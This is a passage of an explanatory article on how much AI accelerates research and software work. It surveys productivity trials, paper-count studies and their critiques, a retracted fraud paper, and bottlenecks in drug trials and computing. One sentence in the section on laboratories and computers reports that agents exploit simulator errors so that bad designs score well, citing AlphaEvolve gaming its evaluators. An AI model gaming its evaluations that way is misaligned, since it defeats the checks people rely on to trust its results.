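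Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments because a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed the models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

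Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it.

### Asking the people who do the work

Researchers might be able to judge how much faster they work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so it partly excludes code that nobody used to bother writing. Seven months earlier, the 132 engineers and researchers surveyed in Anthropic (2025) reported an average gain of 50%.

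People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in codebases they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on those tasks. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

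The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The models were far weaker than today's, and the developers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. METR started a follow-up later in 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, published in February 2026, estimates that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both results were also compatible with no change.

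METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks where AI helps most. Any similar experiment will have this problem, because it gets harder to find people who will work without AI as it becomes more useful.

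Respondents to Anthropic's poll may have misjudged their own speed, as the developers did. The company cites METR's research and expects that the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's output. If everyone produces four times as many experiments but the company has enough computers to run only twice as many, progress doesn't quadruple.

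Another Anthropic estimate relies on its models' judgement instead of its employees'. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. As with code, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure the speed-up. If the 26% had taken people no time, and they had spent the time saved on the rest, they would have done about 1.35 times as much work (1 divided by 0.74). Supervision takes time, which lowers that number, but Claude also helps with much of the work it doesn't lead, which raises it.

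### Are Anthropic's models improving twice as fast?

The most direct measure of the pace of AI research is how quickly models improve. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic treats a doubling as a warning threshold because AI that speeds up its own development could become dangerous before anyone has made it safe. By early November, the company had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as quoted in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

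METR's assessment came out the same week. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that this number had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

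The estimate depends on the method of analysis, and other methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index also covers mainly tasks with clear answers, so progress on tasks without them could be slower. Overall, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

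AI may not have caused all of this acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it about 1.3-fold.

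The biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Even some of the public numbers depend on internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably conclude that there had been one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting acceleration.

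METR's conclusion is somewhat more credible because it surprised people who follow the subject closely, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. After the assessment, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its twofold threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, a month before the company reported that they hadn't.

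OpenAI's November data may be evidence against a large speedup. On the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) noted in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that lines of code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold, while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The commenter argues that if AI were doubling the pace at Anthropic, we would expect a large effect at OpenAI too, since its models aren't far behind.

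This objection is fair, but the number of experiments doesn't measure progress either. OpenAI's computers may have been fully occupied, and AI could still have helped by choosing better experiments or finding bugs before an expensive run. In September OpenAI had reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but cautioned that its computing capacity had grown a lot over the same period. The public evidence best fits a speed-up at Anthropic by a factor of between 1.3 and 2. Whether other developers have gained as much is still unclear.

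### Programmers outside the AI companies

Most programmers don't have unreleased models or $2,400 a day to spend on AI. The best evidence on them comes from an ordinary, if enthusiastic, software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

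The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But much else changed at the company in that period, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. By this comparison, AI raised output by 46%. About 11 or 12% came as soon as a developer began using AI, and most of the rest built up as they used it more.

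The 1.46 estimate could be too low, because the comparison removes anything that affected everyone at once, including help from AI that reached the whole company. It could also be too high, because developers chose how much to use AI. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but that may be because productive people use more of everything, including AI. Two stricter methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only about 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

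The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't appear to have gamed the public target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes also grew faster than routine maintenance. He and colleagues couldn't measure whether customers benefited from the additional code.

Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, many companies depend on old code and shouldn't expect a 44% gain.

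The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

Despite this, developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards. That is reassuring about obvious bugs, but less so about code that works today and will be hard to change in three years, because nobody reverts a change for that reason in the first few months.

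Anthropic has also run into this limit and describes human code review as a new bottleneck. An analysis of its past incidents suggested that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, so moving review to AI doesn't necessarily make it worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17% of recent pull requests in open-source AI projects. People typically reviewed these only somewhat less often than others, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a small number of people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

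He and colleagues regard their company as close to a best case, since it didn't limit how much AI its developers could use. Yet spending on Claude Code was only $856 per developer for all of April 2026. By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using nearly three times that amount in a day, so the gains at ordinary companies may still grow.

Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

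Downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A better version of an accounting program may save its existing users hours without attracting new ones, and download counts miss software that companies write for themselves. But people also have limited time and attention, and someone who is happy with their calendar app has little reason to download another, however easily a programmer can now produce it.

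## What do studies of working scientists find?

Most scientists work outside AI companies, and nobody keeps detailed records of how they spend their days, so most of the evidence on how AI affects them comes from counting their published papers. These counts show fairly clearly that scientists who use AI publish more, but it's much harder to tell whether AI is the reason.

### Papers before and after ChatGPT

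The best-known estimate comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 2.1 million preprints dated January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science and some other fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities).

Few authors said whether they had used a language model, so the team inferred it. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the originals and in the rewrites. A program then estimated how much of each later abstract looked machine-written. The team counted an author as an adopter from the month of their first abstract that scored above a threshold.

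Like the study of 802 developers, this one compared the change among people who had adopted AI with the change among similar people who hadn't, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose adopters go from 10 papers a year to 15, while the other authors go from 10 to 11. The estimated effect is 1.5 ÷ 1.1 = 1.36, or a 36% rise. This estimate is right only if both groups' output would have grown at the same rate without AI.

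Output rose by an estimated 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. On bioRxiv, it rose 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. That fits the idea that AI mainly helped with writing in English, which takes longer in a second language.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't establish cause. For example, a researcher who has just finished three projects might start using ChatGPT because they have three papers to write.

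### How a useless detector can find a rise

*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, May 2026) identified a more specific problem. A detector can flag a paper only in a month when the author posts one, so the date of "adoption" depends on output, which the study is trying to explain.

Suppose each author posts one paper in a random half of all months and nothing in the other half. AI has no effect on them, and a useless detector flags one in five of their papers at random. In 100 typical months, an author posts 50 papers, and the detector flags 10 of them.

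| Month | What the dating rule implies | Papers per month |
|---|---|---|
| Just before "adoption" | It can't be one of the 10 months with a flagged paper, which leaves 90 months with 40 papers | 0.44 |
| "Adoption" | It must contain a flagged paper | 1.00 |
| Any later month | No restriction | 0.50 |

The study compares later months with the month just before adoption. Here, that makes output appear to rise by 12.5% (from 0.444 to 0.50), although nothing has changed. Adding a control group doesn't remove this false increase. Authors whom the detector never flags have only unflagged months, so their output is equally low throughout and there is no change to subtract.

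The bias is larger when authors can post several papers in a month. If papers arrive at random at a steady average rate and the detector flags a share p of them, the false rise is:

1 / (1 − p) − 1

That is 25% if the detector flags one paper in five, and 43% if it flags three in ten.

Renault and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 100,000 authors for whom AI had no effect. In 99.8% of them, the analysis still showed a rise that was statistically significant under a standard test. They then repeated the original analysis on real arXiv data, using their own version of the detector, and found a rise of about 43%. Dating "adoption" instead by the first abstract after ChatGPT's release that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave a rise of about 45%. Assigning the flags at random gave 35% on average, and using the detector on a period that ended before ChatGPT existed still gave 12%.

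This shows that the original graph would look much the same whether or not AI had an effect. It doesn't show that AI has no effect, and Renault and colleagues don't claim that it does.

#### The reply

In August, the original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the bias is real but argue that it's too small to explain their result. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector (14.7%), the detector's estimate was still about 13% higher than the estimate from random flags. With a stricter threshold, it was about 20% higher.

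They also argue that the random flags are an unfair comparison. If AI does raise output, any rule that tends to pick busy months will often pick months just after an author started using it. Random flags would then partly measure the true effect, so a similar-looking graph wouldn't prove that the effect is zero.

More usefully, they tried four designs that avoid the artificially quiet month. In one, they used 2023 papers to identify adopters, then compared the adopters' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17%, or by 25% with the stricter threshold. This design has no control group, so the increase includes any general growth in publishing.

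Another design added later adopters of AI to the control group. Their output has the same artificial jump, which cancels out the bias. The estimate fell to about 7%, which is probably too low because some of the control authors soon started using AI. The other two designs also showed a positive link. None of the four showed a link in data from before ChatGPT.

So a rise of 7% to 25% is easier to believe than one of 36% to 60%. Even the lower range may partly reflect who chose to use AI. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a September review, concludes that AI use is associated with higher output, but that researchers haven't established how much of the difference AI causes.

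Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch matched economists, sociologists and psychologists who had adopted generative AI with non-adopters who had looked almost identical in 2021. The adopters published 15% more than their matches in 2023 and 36% more in 2024, in journals with slightly higher impact factors. But the study identified adopters by words such as "delve" and "meticulous", and people who publish more papers have more chances to use those words. The adopters therefore probably include too many people who were having a productive few years anyway.

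### More papers per scientist, fewer topics

A much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; revised version published in *Nature* in 2026), analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a small language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, papers that used AI as a research method. The 
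study is not evidence about chatbots, though it is easy to mistake for it.

For most of that period, AI meant machine learning trained for one job. The most common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are good at analysing images. Language models appear only from 2023, and Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary. If a biologist used ChatGPT to write code and didn't mention it in the abstract, the paper would count as one without AI.

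Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also led their first project 1.37 years earlier.

These studies compare different people, and again, people who publish more are more likely to count as users. Suppose 1% of papers use AI, entirely at random. A scientist with 100 papers has a 63% chance of having at least one AI paper, while a scientist with 10 papers has a chance of about 10%. AI users would look far more productive even if AI had no effect. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, which makes it more credible, but they don't claim to have fully established cause. These comparisons don't show that AI triples anyone's output.

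Their finding about topics comes from comparing papers instead of people, so it doesn't have this weakness. Hao and colleagues used a program to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew batches of papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers.

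The likely reason is that machine learning needs a lot of data, so scientists who use it work on topics where data is plentiful. Popularity and funding explained almost none of the pattern. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less than usual, which suggests that many groups were working on the same problem without taking much notice of each other.

General-purpose models may not narrow science in the same way, since a scientist can use one without a large dataset. There is some evidence that these models broaden what people read. Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, and Kusumegi and colleagues compared arXiv visitors who came from Bing with those who came from Google. After the change, Bing users opened books 26% more often relative to Google users, and also found newer and less-cited papers. Reading more widely doesn't necessarily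 lead people to study different things, though.

### Has science as a whole changed?

If AI were transforming research, we might expect the literature as a whole to look different after 2022. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues tested this in November in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each measure, such as the variety of topics or the number of authors per paper, they fitted a trend line that could bend in 2022 and tested whether it did.

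One study found that ChatGPT mostly did not make scientific papers more alike. Of 14,484 common words, 796 became significantly more frequent after 2022, including "underscore" and "emphasize", while "delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply. But the overall variety of vocabulary in papers continued its earlier trend. Computer science papers were becoming more alike, but that trend began well before ChatGPT. Topic variety in the health and life sciences seemed to drop after 2022, but most of that drop disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licences and authors' contributions.

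Computer science papers from North America and Asia were exceptions. After 2022, their yearly growth rose from about 1,200 papers to about 3,500 in North America, and from about 1,000 to about 4,500 in Asia. Bekkerman and colleagues associate this with language models. However, unlike Kusumegi and colleagues, they didn't exclude AI research, and AI also became a much more popular subject to study.

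The detailed results include more breaks in trend than the paper's title suggests. In both the health and the life sciences, the number of references, tables and figures in papers grew significantly faster after 2022. The test could also easily miss a real change, because each trend had only eleven yearly data points, three of them after 2022. A result of "no significant break" therefore rules out only a large, abrupt change.

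Hao and colleagues' finding of narrowing and Bekkerman and colleagues' finding of continuity can both be true. Hao and colleagues compared AI papers with other papers, while Bekkerman and colleagues compared the whole literature in different years. AI papers made up only 0.75% of Hao and colleagues' collection, though the share has grown steeply and is higher in recent years. If such a small share of papers covers a 4.63% narrower range of topics, the effect on the whole literature is far too small to show up in a trend line. The two studies also measured topics differently and covered different fields, and most of Hao and colleagues' data predates language models.

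Bekkerman and colleagues' data also runs only up to 2025, just before the biggest changes. Mathematics had the smallest shifts in wording of their five disciplines. But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 1% of mathematics preprints disclosed substantive use of AI in March 2026, and 14% did in a sample from the first 20 days of August. Some of that rise may come from authors being more willing to disclose AI use, but that alone can't easily explain a fourteenfold increase in five months.

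The number of mathematics preprints also rose. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) compares the actual count with a synthetic control, a mix of other data series weighted to track it in earlier years. The gap between the two shows that 2026 was abnormal, but the case that AI caused the rise depends on separate evidence, such as which subfields grew. The rise came before OpenAI released its 722 papers in October.

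### An experiment with 31,020 preprints

Random assignment avoids the problem that scientists who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually large experiment of this kind in *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, using 31,020 arXiv preprints that had been online for one to five months. For about half of the preprints, chosen at random, they emailed the authors a link to comments from a language model, which had reviewed the paper, suggested other titles and checked the grammar. The other authors received nothing.

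Over the next month, the papers with AI feedback averaged 0.044 revisions each, compared with 0.039 for the rest. That is a relative increase of 12.55%, but only one extra revision for every 200 papers, or fewer than 80 across the 15,542 papers in the treated group.

The effect was clearest among authors from places where English isn't an official language, whose revisions rose by 19.9%. For authors in English-speaking countries, the estimate was close to zero. The effect was also clearer among early-career authors. Over the following year, authors who had received the feedback used language models slightly more in their writing, judging by the wording of their abstracts.

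Because the control group got no email, some authors may have revised only because the email reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues doubt this explains the whole effect, since treated authors seemed to make somewhat more substantive changes. Revisions also aren't necessarily improvements. But many authors probably never opened the link, so the effect on those who read the comments could be considerably larger.

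The feedback went out in June and August 2024, so it came from models that are now far out of date. It was also a single unrequested review of a finished paper. The experiment shows that AI comments can change what scientists do, but it does not show how much faster they work when they use an agent every day to write code and analyse data.

### The study that seemed to settle it

For about six months, economists thought they had a much better experiment. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper about the research laboratory of a large American company. Toner-Rodgers (2024) reported that the company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for discovering materials, in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials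 and filed 39% more patents, and product innovation rose by 17%. He also reported that the best researchers nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

The study understandably impressed people, because it seemed to have random assignment, a real industrial laboratory, and results that ran from discovery to product. Other studies had to guess who used AI and then count papers. Futurism reports that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it and that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, called it "fantastic".

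In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) doesn't say what its confidential review found, but notes that the author is no longer at the university. Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the author had thanked in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on the paper's findings. They said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already affecting projections about AI and science.

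The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by someone trained in materials science, lists warning signs that readers might have noticed earlier. Few companies have that many people looking for new materials, and it would be odd for one to run such a careful trial and give the data to a student early in a doctorate. Nearly every result was also clear and statistically significant, which rarely happens with real data on a messy subject. These signs are easier to see in hindsight, and many people had little reason to look closely because the headline result was roughly what they expected.

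Older articles and forecasts about AI and research still cite the paper. Any estimate that relies on its 44% figure should be recalculated without it.

### Inside company laboratories

The remaining evidence from companies is less clear. *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) followed 2,600 listed American companies and the 791,040 patents they applied for between 2011 and 2021 and later received. Three years after first installing an AI product, companies applied for about 19.1% more patents than comparable companies that hadn't adopted AI. Their patents also received more citations from other patents.

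This study dates adoption much better than the paper counts do, because it uses records of software installations, which don't depend on how many patents a company files. Adopters and other companies showed no significant difference in patenting before the installation, but a clear gap appeared about two years after it.

Companies that adopt AI may also be changing in other ways, such as by hiring better managers. To account for this, Acharya and colleagues looked at which companies already recruited from universities with strong AI research in 2010, before most companies had any commercial use for AI. Those companies were more likely to adopt AI later, and the results held when the analysis took this into account. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies that hire from such universities may also be more inventive for other reasons.

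The data counts AI installed anywhere in the company, so the AI may have been forecasting sales instead of helping inventors. The data also ends before ChatGPT's release, and the products include TensorFlow, a toolkit programmers use to build their own models. The 19.1% figure therefore reflects an earlier generation of specialised AI.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* does cover a general-purpose model. In mid-2024, 791 research and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble, which makes nappies, razors and toothpaste, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The organisers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which group an idea came from scored its quality, and the differences from people working alone without AI were:

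| Set-up | Gain in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| One person with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations puts the average person with AI ahead of about 64% of people working alone without it. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it, which matters to a company that has trouble getting its chemists and marketing staff to work together. AI mainly improved the ideas people generated and did little for their ability to choose the best one.

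But the experts judged only written proposals, and nobody had to make or sell the new razor. GPT-4's proposals were also much longer, and the experts may have given some credit for length and polish, though the business problems were real and most ideas were scored by several experts.

Company accounts show less of an effect. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) classifies 21% of the companies in this index of large American businesses as deep users of AI in 2025, and finds no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee. Revenue per employee is a crude measure of research productivity, because a discovery can take years to affect sales, and revenue also depends on prices, competitors and the economy. Still, the finding suggests that if AI was already making these companies' laboratories much more productive, the gains hadn't yet reached their revenue.

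### What paper counts miss

A count of papers gives PSI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture the same weight as a routine paper that nobody reads. A scientist who splits one study into two papers also raises the count without discovering anything more. Useful findings could therefore grow more slowly than the number of papers, just as software releases grew more slowly than the amount of code.

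Some of the additional papers are probably weak. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among preprints with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among AI-assisted preprints, the pattern reversed. Good prose used to be modest evidence that the author had taken care, but reviewers can no longer rely on it, even as they have more submissions to read.

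But counts can also make AI's effect look too small. The detectors scan only abstracts, so they miss AI use in writing code, analysing data or searching the literature. A physicist who uses an agent for all of that but writes the abstract without AI ends up in the comparison group, which makes AI users look less exceptional.

Scientists may also spend the time they save on something other than another paper. If AI halves the time an analysis takes, a biologist might add a control experiment, which makes the result more reliable but doesn't increase the number of papers. Much industrial research is also never published. A battery chemist who uses an agent to rule out forty bad electrolytes in a week may save the company months of testing without publishing a paper.

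## Which steps of research stay slow?

A battery chemist who rules out forty bad electrolytes in a week still has to charge and discharge test cells for weeks to learn whether the remaining ones last. As AI speeds up its part of a project, the other parts take up a larger share of the total time. In 1967, Gene Amdahl used the same reasoning to argue that adding processors to a computer would help less than people hoped.

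### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and AI does a share p of it s times as fast. That share now takes p/s, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The whole project speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A drug typically takes over 12 years to get from a promising compound to approval, according to *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization*. In a hypothetical 12-year programme with 3 years of discovery and 9 years of trials and approval, discovery's share of the time, p, is 0.25. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast, the programme takes 0.3 + 9 = 9.3 years, an overall speed-up of 1.29 times. Even instant discovery would leave 9 years, a speed-up of 1.33 times.

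The formula covers the time one project takes and assumes that the slow steps stay the same, so it leaves out other ways AI could increase output. If AI raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in twelve to one in six, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, though each would take as long as before. A company that discovers drugs ten times as fast can also start ten times as many trials. After nine years, it would get ten times as many drugs a year, if it could find the patients and the money.

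People can also redesign the slow steps. If trials and approval took six years instead of nine, and discovery were still ten times as fast, the programme would take 6.3 years. That is a speed-up of 1.9 times, much more than instant discovery alone could give.

### Clinical trials and approval

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, fits the formula closely. Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug's target at the end of 2019 and then to design the molecule. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* puts the preclinical phase at about 18 months, compared with a typical four to five years. The company's chief executive told reporters that after this phase, a drug moves at the same pace as everyone else's.

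*Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that Insilico hopes for approval in September 2030. That would be a little under 11 years after it found the target. If discovery had taken four and a half years and everything else had stayed the same, the total would have been nearly 14 years. If the rest goes to plan, AI will have made the programme about 1.28 times as fast.

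The final trial needs 320 patients at about 50 sites, and each patient takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico announced the trial in July 2026 and expects the last patient to join in November 2028. Finding the patients will therefore take more than twice as long as treating each one. AI can't shorten a year of treatment, but it might help hospitals find suitable patients sooner.

Clinical development across the drug industry isn't getting faster so far. The median time a drug spent in clinical development rose from 8.9 years in 2024 to 10 in 2025, matching the peak of 2022, and the average time to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months. These figures come from IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, and appear in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026). The gaps between one trial and the next also grew by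 three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies spend those gaps making decisions and preparing documents, which language models could plausibly speed up. IQVIA expects this too, but it has a financial interest because it sells the service.

#### Do AI-designed drugs fail less often?

Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, Phase II trials give the first real evidence of whether it works, and Phase III trials confirm the result in more patients. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of 24 AI-generated molecules had succeeded in Phase I by the end of 2023, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. IQVIA's newer data, limited to small companies' programmes with verified use of AI, gives a Phase I success rate of 75%. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that this is well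 above the rate for similar companies without AI, but that the two groups do about equally well in Phase II. Too few of the AI drugs have gone through Phase III to compare.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation. Safety depends largely on the molecule's properties, which AI is good at optimising. Whether a drug works also depends on whether its target drives the disease, which a better molecule can't change. But even the advantage in Phase I may partly reflect the choice of projects. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI programmes pursue well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely with or without AI.

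The effect on the number of approved drugs depends mostly on Phase II. At typical rates, 52% of drugs pass Phase I, 28.9% of those pass Phase II, and 8.1% of all drugs that enter trials reach approval. These figures imply that about 54% of the drugs that pass Phase II go on to approval. If that last figure stays the same:

| Phase I success | Phase II success | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials | Drugs tested in Phase II per approval |
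|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 29% | 8 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 29% | 12 | 6.4 |
| 75% | 40% | 16 | 4.6 |

Better results in Phase I alone would raise approvals by almost half, more than the 29% gain from faster discovery. But each approval would still require as many Phase II trials, so the saving would be in Phase I trials, which are the smallest and cheapest.

It isn't clear which row describes AI-designed drugs. An early analysis found that about 40% of them succeeded in Phase II and called this ordinary. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that PitchBook, a financial data company, compares the same 40% with a current industry average of 29% and calls it an improvement. The 40% comes from only about ten completed trials. With four successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, so the data can't show which view is right.

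By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug from Takeda, may be the first to be approved, although people dispute whether it counts as an AI drug. It beat an existing treatment, Sotyktu, in a Phase III trial, and Taylor expects it to go on sale in 2027 (*Takeda’s TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*, 2026).

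That comparison also shows why trials tend to get harder. A new drug has to compete with everything that already works, and it takes more patients to detect a small improvement than a large one. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) list this among the reasons the cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, adjusted for inflation. They add that AI could make recruitment harder if it produces treatments tailored to small groups of patients, because each trial would have fewer people to recruit from.

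### Laboratories and computers

As ideas become easier to produce, the time and money needed to test them matter more. GNoME, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, identified 380,000 crystal structures that should be stable (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*). In 2023, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, tried to make 58 materials in 17 days. At that pace, one laboratory would need about 300 years to try all of GNoME's candidates, and a hundred would need about three. Robots make testing them all more a question of money than of feasibility, at least for materials they can make from powders.

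In other fields, extra funding takes much longer to increase capacity. Testing a theory in particle physics may require the Large Hadron Collider or a facility that doesn't exist yet, and such machines take years to build. But tests can also become much cheaper. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, so sequencing no longer limits genetics the way it used to.

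Agents could avoid some experiments by using simulations or existing data. Tomašev and colleagues consider both useful as filters but not as replacements for experiments. Hospital records can show that people who take a drug live longer without showing that the drug is the reason. A simulation lets an agent change one thing at a time. But agents are good at finding simulator errors that make a bad design score well, as AlphaEvolve did when it exploited gaps in its evaluators.

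Experiments in AI research need computing power. In a piece for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett argue that researchers' effort and computing power probably complement each other, so that more of one helps less and less if the other stays fixed. Their evidence is that the computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have grown at similar rates, three- to fourfold a year, though they acknowledge this could be a coincidence. If they are right, automated researchers would speed up AI progress only until they were using all the available computers, and any further speedup would require more chips. Anthropic also names chip production and electricity grids as possible limits, although it doesn't expect progress to stall.

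### Peer review and checking

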